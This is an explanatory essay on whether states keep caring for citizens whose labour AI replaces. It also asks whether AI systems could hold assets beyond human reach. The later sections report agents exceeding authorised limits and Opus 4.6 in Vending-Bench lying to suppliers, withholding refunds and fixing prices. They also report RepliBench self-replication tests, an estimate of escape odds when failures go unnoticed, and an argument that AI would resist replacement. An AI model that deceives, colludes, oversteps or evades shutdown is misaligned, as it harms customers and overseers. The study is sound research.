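The danger of revolt is hard to measure because a well-timed concession prevents the revolt that would have revealed it. Aidt and Jensen instead measured the danger by counting revolutions in other countries. When Parisians revolted in 1848, the Danish king had a new reason to fear a revolt in Copenhagen, even if nothing had changed there.

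A study of Europe from 1820 to 1938 found that, in 12 Western European countries, one additional revolution elsewhere was associated with an increase of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. In a larger group of countries, it was associated with a 75 per cent rise in the odds of a voting reform. That would raise a 5 per cent chance of reform in a given year to about 8 per cent. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* lists Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands as countries that reformed after the revolutions of 1848.

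Aidt and Jensen controlled for income, education, war, trade and inequality, among other factors. They calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least two and a half times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. But news of a revolution can spread hope and new ideas as well as fear, and some ministers may have supported reform because the revolutionaries persuaded them. The study is good evidence that the threat of revolution helped people win the vote, but weaker evidence of how much of the change that threat explains.

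Being needed did not protect the vote in several European countries between the wars. Aidt and Jensen record that Italy, Austria, Spain, Portugal and Germany turned away from democracy in that period. All five countries still needed their people to work, and Germany needed millions of them as soldiers. Being needed may still have limited what rulers could do in other ways.

### Oil and democracy

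Of existing states, oil states come closest to being able to live without taxing their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether oil makes governments less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He related each country's score on a 0 to 10 democracy scale to its oil and mineral exports five years earlier, controlling for its income, earlier democracy score, Muslim population size and OECD membership.

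A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 45 per cent of GDP, lost around 1.5 points because of that reliance. A country equally reliant on other minerals lost 2.1 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. Ross notes that farming employs more people, yields little excess profit and brings the state less money. The pattern fits the idea that states treat people better when they need their labour, but his comparison can't show whether the labour or the money made the difference.

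The effect was much larger in poor countries. By Ross's estimates, a discovery that yielded $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. He saw no clear effect in Norway, Britain or the United States. Since the leading AI companies are mostly in rich countries or in China, which is not a democracy, the average result for oil states is a poor guide to what will happen there.

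Ross considered three explanations for why oil might hinder democracy. Oil money may let a government keep taxes low and buy support, it may pay for stronger security forces, or it may bring wealth without the education and new kinds of work that usually encourage democracy. He found at least some support for each. When he accounted for governments' reliance on taxes on income, profits, goods and services, the estimated effect of oil fell by only 17 per cent. This is a reason for caution about the intelligence curse, which relies heavily on the loss of taxes from workers, but the test is rough because his measure combines taxes on workers with taxes on companies.

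Oil states differ from other countries in many ways, some of them hard to measure. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before it had any oil, so comparing it with Denmark may reveal little about the effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Ross had himself reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used this kind of method.

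Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that the resource curse began only around 1980. As late as 1949, only four countries produced more than $100 worth of oil per person, and foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. Governments took control of that profit in the 1970s, mainly by nationalising the companies' assets.

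From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of the others. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries that produced more than $500 worth of oil per person as oil-rich, the difference was fivefold.

They also criticised Haber and Menaldo for concluding that 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries had benefited or suffered no harm. Many of these countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had moved further and faster, so oil may still have slowed democratisation. One of the two critics was defending his own earlier work, so this was not an independent check. But the critics used Haber and Menaldo's data, and the historical explanation makes sense.

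If the explanation is right, the outcome depends on who receives the money. A government that taxes or owns the AI companies might come to resemble an oil state after the 1970s. If private companies keep most of the profit, the period before the 1970s is a closer match. An important difference is that the AI companies may be in the same country as the government they want to influence.

The studies also mostly explain why autocracies survive, not why democracies fail. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found that sudden resource income had no effect on the political system of democracies. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) reached a similar result by comparing countries that discovered oil with combinations of similar countries that did not. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, they found that most countries became less democratic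 after a discovery, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. These findings are encouraging for democracies that grow rich from AI, but the democracies studied still needed their people, because oil has never replaced the work of a whole population.

### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Autocracies with similar oil incomes can treat their people very differently. The Intelligence Curse quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same ruler since that decade.

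| Child deaths per 1,000 live births | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oman** | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| **Equatorial Guinea** | 263 | 109 | 89 |

Oman's death rate fell by 94 per cent and Equatorial Guinea's by 59 per cent. The comparison slightly favours Oman, which began to export oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea earned little from oil until the mid-1990s. But 15 years of high income should have been enough to bring Equatorial Guinea's rate below that of much poorer neighbours. The president's small circle kept the money, and the state hardly existed outside the security services.

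Eibl and Hertog think the difference came from the threats rulers faced. In the 1960s and early 1970s, left-wing rebels in the Omani region of Dhofar tried to overthrow the monarchy. Sultan Qaboos, who took power in 1970, fought them and also built clinics, schools and roads. In a wider statistical test, Eibl and Hertog found that threats to the central government led to more generous welfare only in oil-rich countries, which suggests that rulers need both a reason to be generous and the money to pay for it.

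The Intelligence Curse warns against relying on this route. A ruler who buys off a rebellion still gains nothing from his people's work, and may go back to repression later. Surveillance and autonomous drones could also make revolt much less threatening. These are good reasons to doubt that a future sultan would have to make the same choice. But Oman's record is some evidence that such generosity can last. The rebellion was over by 1976, but child deaths kept falling for more than three decades. Omanis were far safer than Equatorial Guineans, though neither could vote their ruler out.

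When Norway found oil, it already had a strong democracy, an honest civil service, working courts and an active press, so no small group could simply take the money. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The Intelligence Curse quotes Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised Norway's finance ministry and doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, and few countries start from that position.

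The Norwegian state still needs its people. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and much of it from taxes on wages and spending. It also needs Norwegian soldiers, nurses and tax officials. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large income from a resource, but full automation would be a much harder test.

### Soldiers and taxes on the rich

Military service may have given ordinary people more power over taxation than the vote did. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries for their book *Taxing the Rich* (2016). They found that governments imposed very high taxes on the rich mainly when they raised mass armies, especially for the two world wars. The top US income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918.

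Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to a popular belief that if the state forced poor men to risk their lives while factory owners profited from the war, fairness required it to conscript wealth too. In an earlier study of inheritance taxes in 19 countries between 1816 and 2000, they compared rate changes in countries that fought mass wars or extended the vote with changes elsewhere. They found that war had a strong effect on rates and extending the vote had little.

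Governments at war also need money quickly, and the rich have more of it. In *War mobilization or war destruction?* (2019), Lukas Haffert asks how much of the change was due to mobilisation. These causes are difficult to separate because they usually came together in the world wars.

The finding weakens the case for relying on voters to tax the owners of AI, since a poor majority did not automatically vote for very high taxes on the rich. But a country can support its people without relying mainly on taxes on the rich. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and built one of the world's most generous welfare states, paid for largely by broad taxes on wages and spending.

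Rulers had begun to need fewer soldiers long before modern AI. Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that railways made mass armies practical and that precision weapons later made them less useful. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and its top income tax rate fell from 70 per cent to 28 per cent by 1988. The fall had many causes, and Americans kept their pensions and votes. This case suggests that a population's claim on the rich can weaken when it loses the leverage of being needed as soldiers, without leading to abandonment, but it doesn't show what happens when people lose their other kinds of leverage too.

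### Schools that teach obedience

Drago and Laine argue that states pay for schools because educated people pay more tax. Agustina Paglayan's research points to another reason. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), she used data on 109 countries over 200 years and found that, on average, becoming democratic made little or no difference to primary school enrolment. In three quarters of the countries that became democratic, most children had access to primary school before the change.

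In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Paglayan argues that many rulers, frightened by internal conflict, built schools because they hoped that children who learned obedience would not rebel as adults. In Chile, for instance, the government expanded primary schooling after a civil war in 1859, particularly in provinces that had rebelled. This doesn't rule out economic motives, which may have mattered more for secondary schools, universities and later periods.

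Kulveit and colleagues cite Paglayan to argue that mass schooling was a response to the state's dependence on its citizens. Her evidence supports this only if "dependence" includes the need for obedience. A state that no longer needed skilled workers might still pay for schools, which contradicts the simplest version of the intelligence curse. But its reason would be to make children loyal, and it would lose that reason too if surveillance controlled people more cheaply than teachers did.

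South Korea and Taiwan also show how hard it is to identify a ruler's motive. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that autocratic governments there had to invest in their people. Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise fear of communism, which led South Korea to redistribute half of its farmland in 1949 and Taiwan to redistribute about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. They think the resulting increase in equality reduced unrest and so delayed democracy. Both explanations may be partly right. A government can adopt similar policies whether it needs people for industry or fears they will rebel, so we can't tell from the policies alone which motive mattered.

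### People whom states support although they do not work

Pensioners are a strong counter-example to the claim that states care only for useful people. OECD countries spend an average of about 8 per cent of GDP on public pensions, and few recipients will ever work again. Many of these countries also pay for the care of people with severe disabilities who have never had a job.

Drago and Laine could reply that these groups still have leverage. Pensioners vote more than most people do. In the 2020 American presidential election, about 76 per cent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with about 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. Without pensions, their working children would have to support them, and people in work expect to need a pension themselves one day. According to Carvalho, advanced economies created pensions and other parts of the welfare state to prevent socialist revolution,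 so pensions may have begun as a concession to dangerous workers, even though they now look like kindness.

Full automation would remove only part of this leverage. Pensioners would still have votes and legal claims, but they would no longer have working relatives whom the state needed to keep happy. Everyone else would be in the same position. The case of pensioners therefore shows that the vote and a sense of fairness can protect people who don't work, as long as a working population backs them.

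Disabled people have weaker protection, since they are fewer and often poorer. But in July 2025, despite no threat of a popular revolt, the British government abandoned plans to restrict its main disability benefit after its own members of parliament threatened to vote against them. Some claimants have jobs, but many do not, and the cuts would have saved the state money.

Where people can't vote a government out, having working relatives may not be enough to secure old people decent support from the state. Around 2022, China's basic pension for rural and other residents outside the employee scheme averaged only about 200 yuan a month, while retired urban employees received more than 3,000. Millions of these older villagers had children who worked in the cities. The gap partly reflects the much larger contributions urban employees had made to their scheme, but it also shows how little a state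 may give old people who have few ways to demand more.

Being needed as a group does not guarantee power, because people must also be able to act together and withhold what others need. In the Gulf monarchies of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population and do nearly all the work in private companies. Either economy would stop without them, but they have no vote and employers can usually replace any one of them. Citizens, whose work matters far less, receive free health care, secure public jobs and other benefits.

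These citizens are an imperfect model of economic irrelevance because their rulers belong to the same society, recruit them into the government and depend on their loyalty. Both countries introduced military service for male citizens in the 2010s, although oil had funded their governments for decades. The citizens' position resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

### AI and democracy in 2026

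Political scientists have only begun to study AI's effect on the economic basis of democracy. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint posted in May before peer review, argues that AI may strain democracy unless governments gradually adopt new policies. It notes that forecasts differ widely on which occupations are at risk. Many people fear for their own jobs, but most seem optimistic about AI overall. Survey answers vary with age and question wording.

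This uncertainty could matter even if every vote still counts, because voters can hardly punish a government for failing to prevent something they disagree about or don't expect. Technology companies, meanwhile, know what they want. The preprint argues that the huge cost of training and running AI has concentrated capital and given the technology sector a stronger interest in regulatory capture, which means bending the rules in its own favour. Democracy might therefore weaken while the state still needs its workers, because a small group with a clear interest organises faster than a large group without one.

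Unemployment could also damage democracy by making voters angry. Dorrell notes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that about 30 per cent of German workers were unemployed in 1933, when Hitler took power, and that trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose during the euro crisis. Angry voters may use their political power to support a leader who then takes it away. But the German case is extreme, and the other three countries remained democracies, so high unemployment does not have to end in dictatorship.

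The preprint and Goldstein and Salib's more hopeful essay are both mainly forecasts, since AI has not yet replaced most paid work in any democracy.

### What evidence could decide the question

Every ruler in these studies still needed people. Oil reduced the need for taxpayers, and modern weapons reduced the need for infantry, but somebody had to fly the aircraft, guard the palace and run the ports. The past can therefore show what tends to happen when rulers lose one reason to look after people. Full automation could remove several reasons at once, and the combined effect might be much larger than the separate effects suggest. It might also be smaller if the economy grew so much that supporting everyone cost rulers almost nothing, but no oil state has experienced growth on that scale.

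An early test would be to look at countries where tax revenue shifts from wages to the profits of AI companies. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment provided just over 67 per cent of government revenue in the United States in 2024, and 46 per cent in Britain. If these shares fell sharply, researchers could check whether spending on schools, health and poorer people fell too. They would need to compare these countries with similar ones whose revenue had not shifted in this way, to avoid repeating the mistake Andersen and Ross found in the earlier research on oil.

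Ireland is already a small example of a state that depends on a few companies for revenue. Corporation tax supplies more than a quarter of its tax revenue, and ten companies, mostly foreign, pay more than half of that. If such dependence were enough to make a democracy neglect its citizens, Ireland should eventually show signs of it. If Ireland continues to treat its citizens well, that would count against this simple version of the theory, though the country still relies heavily on taxes from its workers.

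Researchers could also compare how governments respond to protest before and after they automate their police and armies. If automated forces led to more arrests and fewer concessions, even in countries with similar laws and protests, that would support the fear that automation makes repression easier. If unemployed majorities in democracies won higher taxes on AI companies, and governments kept paying them after protests had become harmless, that would greatly strengthen the case that votes and institutions can protect people who are no longer needed.

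The evidence will be hard to interpret because revenue from wage taxes might shrink years before machines could replace most soldiers and officials. If a government treated people well during those years, it might do so out of decency, because voters demanded it, or because it still feared the public. The clearest test would come only after the government no longer needed people's obedience either, when they might be unable to do anything about a bad result.

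## Whether AI systems could hold resources of their own

The evidence on political power covers only human rulers and owners. Borretti, Critch, and Kulveit and his co-authors describe futures in which even the owners lose control. Those futures depend largely on whether an AI system could control money, land or computers that no person can take back. If it could, a government that wanted to support everyone might be unable to collect the money to do so.

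The person who controls property isn't always its legal owner. A two-year-old may own a house that her trustees manage, and a thief can spend money that isn't his. An AI system could likewise control a fortune it had no legal right to, or legally own one while its maker made all the decisions about it.

### Four steps to independent control

Suppose a chain of garden centres uses AI to buy its stock. At first, the AI only recommends purchases, such as 4,000 bags of compost, and a manager decides whether to pay for them. Many companies already work this way.

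At the second step, the AI spends money within limits. The chain lets it place any order below $500 with suppliers on an approved list. The manager no longer sees each payment in advance, but she can change the limit or the list at any time. Software that trades shares or buys advertising has worked like this for years, often with far higher limits.

At the third step, the AI runs the firm for a nominal owner. It chooses the suppliers, prices, staff and new sites, and the owner signs whatever it gives her. She no longer knows enough about the business to set sensible limits, but her name is on the company register and the bank account, so the bank will stop all payments if she tells it to. Small experimental shops have come close to this. Claims about larger firms need care, because when the Chinese games company NetDragon named a "virtual" chief executive for a subsidiary in 2022, people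 still owned the group and sat on its board.

At the fourth step, no person can in practice reclaim the assets. The money may not be in a bank, or the company that holds it may have no owner whom a court could order to hand it over. People may also depend on the assets too much to reclaim them. A government might have the legal right to shut down an AI-run food supplier but be unable to do so without causing hunger.

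An AI system has sole control of assets only if it can move them and people can't. In 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a piece of shared code on the Ethereum network and locked up digital currency then worth about $150 million. No person or AI could move it afterward. An experiment in October 2024 came closer to giving an AI sole control. Developers from Nous Research and Flashbots gave an AI agent a social media account and a digital wallet, and kept the passwords in a sealed part of a processor that the developers couldn't read. The arrangement was temporary, and the computer's owner could still unplug it.

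No AI system is known to hold substantial assets in this way. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded what their operators had authorised, but breaking limits for a few days does not by itself give an agent assets that nobody can recover.

### How spending limits rise

A firm can move from the second step to the third without anyone deciding to give up control. Suppose the garden chain doubles the AI's spending limit whenever six months pass without a costly mistake. After five years the limit has risen from $500 to $512,000, and each increase looked reasonable at the time. Managers who no longer place orders forget what things should cost and which suppliers are honest, so lowering the limit becomes harder. It also becomes more expensive if rival chains raise their AIs' limits too.

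This route may stop here, because the owner can still sell the chain or replace the software, and her creditors can still seize the stock. It reaches the fourth step only if something also prevents people from using those powers.

### Companies without human members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 and 2015 that company law might already allow a business that nobody owns. He relied on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners can write most of its rules. A founder could set up an LLC, give it money, sign an agreement that it will act on the decisions of a particular computer program, and then resign. The LLC would still be a legal person that could own property and make contracts, and the program would decide what it did.

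The model law that many American states have followed dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that the founder's agreement could override this rule because the model law does not prohibit changing it. If that failed, the founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and withdraw from both.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejects this interpretation, arguing that legislators never intended to create companies without members and that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes that way. The law professor Lynn LoPucki thinks Bayern is broadly right and finds this alarming. He expects companies controlled by algorithms would do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. He also thinks no single government could stop them, because a company can move its registration to a place with weaker rules, and governments often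 don't know who controls the companies they register.

Nobody appears to have tested Bayern's argument in court. A company without members would also need a bank account, and banks have to identify the people behind their customers. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires the directors of a corporation to be human, but an LLC doesn't need directors. Bayern's method might therefore get round one legal obstacle, but the program would still have to run a profitable business.

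### How agents pay

Technology companies have begun building payment systems for AI agents. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a customer signs a digital instruction such as "buy two tickets for at most $200 when they go on sale". The seller and the bank can check this instruction, which records the limit the customer set.

Other systems require less human involvement. Coinbase's x402, introduced in May 2025, lets a website charge a program automatically and receive the money within seconds. Payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The program needs only a secret key to pay, and the payment doesn't reveal whether a person or a machine used the key.

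The kind of money also affects whether people can get it back. The companies behind the two largest stablecoins can freeze tokens, and both have done so at the request of police. Bitcoin has no issuer, so whoever has the key controls the money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet, though people called the chatbot an AI with its own money.

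### Argentina's proposed companies

Argentina's government wants to give AI-run businesses their own legal form. In May 2026 it sent Congress a draft replacement for the 1972 company law. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), the new kind of company could sign contracts and hold assets, and would not need human shareholders.

The draft provides for an "automated company", which needs no employees for its ordinary operation, and a decentralised autonomous organisation, which runs on rules recorded in software. AI agents could write those rules. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* points out that the company would hold the rights and assets, and the AI system would not become a legal person. But researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original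 text even allowed a board of AI agents, so this distinction might not matter much in practice.

The Next Web reports that even the most autonomous form of company in the draft needs a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is set up. It also needs a human compliance officer where rules against money laundering apply. Article 1 of Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026) defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to a business, which fits awkwardly with a company that has no shareholders.

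Harari objected that nobody can send an AI to prison, so removing accountable humans would leave a gap in liability. President Milei replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente Javier Milei, 2026) that if AI-run firms are riskier, victims have more need of a named company with assets they can claim. He also thought an AI might be more careful than a human executive, because Harari had compared bankruptcy for an AI to death.

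Milei's first argument is reasonable if the company has enough assets. If it has $10,000 and causes $10 million of damage, legal personhood lets the victims sue it, but they will recover very little. His second argument depends on the AI caring about the company's survival. Bankruptcy might not deter an AI that could run another company the next day.

The academic proposal behind the draft dealt with some of these problems. It came from Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic. Pessarini reports in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* that it included supervisory bodies, insurance, a committee of people who would share liability, and an off switch, none of which the government's text specifies.

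In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, said her side would seek changes to the bill that required responsible humans. More than thirty civil organisations then asked her to remove both forms from the bill, as Argentina's main industrial association had already done, according to Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026). The bill was still in committee in late September, so the final version may be much less radical than what Milei described.

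### Laws that deny AI personhood

Under existing American law, an AI system is property, so anything it earns belongs to somebody else. Several states are trying to keep it that way with new laws. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on these bills, counts twelve states that have considered them since 2022.

| Place | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Idaho, North Dakota, Utah** | Denies AI legal personhood | Law since 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
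| **Tennessee** | Excludes AI, software and machines from the legal meaning of "person" | Law since April 2026 |
| **Oklahoma** | Denies AI legal personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| **Ohio** | Bars AI from owning or controlling property and from running companies | In a House committee in March 2026 |
| **Missouri** | Bars AI from holding title to property and from company office | Before a Senate committee in March 2026 |
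| **Argentina** | Allows companies run by AI, with human shareholders optional | In committee in September 2026 |

The sponsors have several motives. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions AI candidates for public office as well as robot executives. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, and Ohio's sponsor cited the belief that humans are made in God's image. None of the measures The Regulatory Review examined has an expiry date.

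A law that only denies AI personhood would not stop someone from setting up an ordinary company and letting an AI run it. The Ohio and Missouri bills would also bar AI from managing companies. *Ohio House Bill 469* would assign everything associated with an AI system to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, so a person would always legally own the assets. But a court could not empty a wallet without its key, even if it knew who owned the wallet. It is also unclear what Ohio would do about a company from another state that allowed AI managers.

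In 2017 the European Parliament suggested "electronic persons" as a possible legal status for the most advanced robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the European Commission never proposed a law to create that status.

### A shop run by Claude

The best-documented attempt to let an AI run a business is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, and had its own model, Claude, run it under the name Claudius. The shop lost money in the first phase. Employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

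For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. Claudius also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop expanded to New York and London and that weekly losses became rare.

Claudius also got an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which was supposed to stop it from giving goods away. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one message, it reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining amount by more than $60. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Cash's management. The two agents ran on the same model, so Cash shared many of Claudius's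 weaknesses.

People still had to rescue the shop from bad decisions. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. An employee also convinced Claudius, with no evidence, that a colleague named Mihir had won an election to be chief executive.

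Claudius could set prices and collect payments, but it had to ask a human before buying anything, and people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. The experiment therefore falls between the second and third steps. Its customers were mostly Anthropic employees who enjoyed tricking it, which made the test harder than ordinary trade in one way, but it was easier in another because they wanted the experiment to continue and nobody relied on the shop for a living.

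In late 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters tested a similar machine in their newsroom and persuaded it to give away almost all its stock, including a games console. They used forged company documents to overrule its AI manager. A business that people can easily persuade to give away its assets will not stay rich for long, whether or not it has legal rights.

### Simulated businesses

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI manages a vending machine. In the version released in November 2025, the AI starts with $500 and has one simulated year to earn as much as it can. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with complaints. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

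Opus 4.6 earned its higher score partly by being ruthless. Andon Labs reported that it promised customers refunds it did not send, lied to suppliers, and agreed on prices with competing AI systems. Claudius had lost money because it tried too hard to please people. Opus 4.6 may have behaved this way because it recognised that it was in a simulation, so the result doesn't show how it would treat real customers.

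Both kinds of test have become easier for newer models, but neither shows that an AI could keep a business going for years. A real firm also has to deal with lawsuits, tax inspections, new competitors and broken freezers. In these experiments, the owner could also end the business at any time.

### Tests of self-replication

An AI that runs on its owner's computers can't have much independence, because the owner can switch it off. One that copied itself to rented computers would be much harder to stop, but it would need money for rent to keep running.

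The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the necessary skills in *RepliBench* (2025). Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, covered obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's files, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task, and in nine groups on the hardest versions. The models could often rent computers but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

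In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. It added that the tests used simplified tasks in controlled conditions. To succeed in the real world, a model would have to complete many steps in sequence without being noticed, which the institute thought unlikely for the models it had tested. Companies have since released considerably more capable models, so the results are out of date as a guide to what the best systems could do by October 2026.

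The institute's point about detection matters a great deal because an AI can keep trying if nobody notices its failures. If replication takes five steps and an AI has an 80 per cent chance of completing each, it has about a 33 per cent chance of completing all five in one attempt. Over ten unnoticed attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 98 per cent. But if each failed attempt carries a 50 per cent chance that someone catches the AI and shuts it down for good, its overall chance of success stays below 50 per cent, however many times it tries.

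### The case for letting AI own property

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people would be safer if some AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They mean systems that can plan over long periods, have goals that differ from ours, and are powerful enough to be dangerous. The argument doesn't depend on whether such systems are conscious.

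Under existing law, a company can switch off or retrain any AI it owns. If one system shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the owner has good reason to replace it. The system then has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to act before it can. Each side may attack because it fears the other will, although both would prefer peace.

Suppose, for example, that people and AI systems would each have resources worth 50 if both kept the peace but didn't trade. A surprise attack would leave the attacker with 70 and the victim with nothing. If both attacked, the war would destroy 20 of the combined 100, and each side would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80, for an expected value of 40.

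| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the peace** | 50 each | 100 each |
| **One side attacks by surprise** | 70 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 70 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| **Both attack** | 40 each | 40 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if neither attacked. With trade, each side does better by keeping the peace if the other does too, but it should still attack if it expects an attack, so peace requires some trust. With these numbers, each side should keep the peace if it thinks there is at least a 57 per cent chance that the other will. If trade made peace worth 1,000 to each side, a 4 per cent chance would be enough.

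Salib and Goldstein don't think a promise to leave AI systems alone would be enough. People would give something up and get nothing in return, so they might later break the promise. A single peace treaty wouldn't work either, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. They want many small deals instead, such as computing power in exchange for a new medicine. An AI that could own things would also have something to lose, so courts could fine it for fraud or violence.

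They would not give AI every right people have. They oppose giving it the right to copy itself freely, improve its own abilities or keep its activities secret, since each could help it become powerful enough to win a war with few losses. They take no firm position on whether AI should be able to vote.

### The objection that ownership would speed disempowerment

The obvious danger is that AI systems would use their rights to become richer and more powerful. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make matters worse if a moderately powerful AI used its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer feared people or gained from trading with them. But they argue that without rights, such an AI would have a reason to attack at once, so rights would at least delay the conflict. Salib and Goldstein would also bar AI systems from buying weapons or political influence.

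This reply depends on the claim that conflict is nearly certain unless AI systems have rights. If engineers can make AI systems that accept correction, or can detect the ones that don't, there may be no conflict to prevent. Giving such systems property would then add a risk without reducing any other. The ban on buying influence would also be hard to enforce, because governments already struggle to stop rich companies from buying it.

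If AI systems' wealth grew faster than people's, AI systems could eventually own more than people do without anyone attacking people or breaking a contract. Suppose AI systems own $1 billion in total and people own $500 trillion. If the AI systems' wealth grows by 20 per cent a year and people's by 3 per cent, the AI systems catch up in 86 years. At 50 per cent a year, they catch up in 35. No fund has grown at either rate for anything close to that long, and growth would probably slow as the good opportunities ran out.

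Trade protects people only if the other side would lose something without them, so it doesn't protect people whom nobody needs. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage to keep human work valuable, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage, and they accept that the argument fails if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy. Their model also treats humanity as a single trader. Landowners might have plenty to sell to an AI, while an unemployed tenant has nothing. The AI could stay at peace with the landowners to keep trading with them and still have no reason to care what happens to the tenant.

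In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a scenario in which people come to see robots as friends and campaign for their rights. Robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030 and soon become the main producers, consumers and voters. Solar panels for the machines then replace farms, and most people starve. They present this as one possible path and give no probability for it. The scenario also includes voting rights for AI, which Salib and Goldstein's proposal does not require.

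The case for AI property is strongest for systems that people can't control but that still need people, because property rights are unnecessary if people can control the systems and won't keep the peace if the systems need nobody. It would be hard to know in advance which of these kinds a new system was.

### How irrelevance and AI wealth could feed each other

If most people became economically irrelevant, AI systems could gain resources more easily. A firm with no human staff has nobody who might notice its software moving money to an account the owner can't reach. People who lose their jobs also lose the skills they would need to take the work back. A government that depended on taxes from AI-run companies would be reluctant to close them, even if it was no longer sure who controlled them.

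If AI systems held their own resources, more people could also become irrelevant, because AI systems would probably spend money differently from human owners. An AI investor would be more likely to buy chips and electricity than to pay extra for a human nurse or singer. As AI systems came to do a larger share of the spending, demand for human company would shrink as a share of the economy. Competition for land and electricity could raise the cost of living.

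Either development could happen alone. If a few families owned perfectly obedient machines, most people could be irrelevant although no AI held anything of its own. Drago and Laine worry about this outcome, as does Frase. An AI could also control a large fund while most people still had jobs, and it might even create work. Salib and Goldstein imagine AI systems that pay people well to maintain their computers, and Claudius tried to hire a guard because it couldn't watch its fridge itself. An AI with money but no robots needs people to do physical work, so AI-held resources would threaten jobs much less if they came before capable robots than after.

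### Signs to measure

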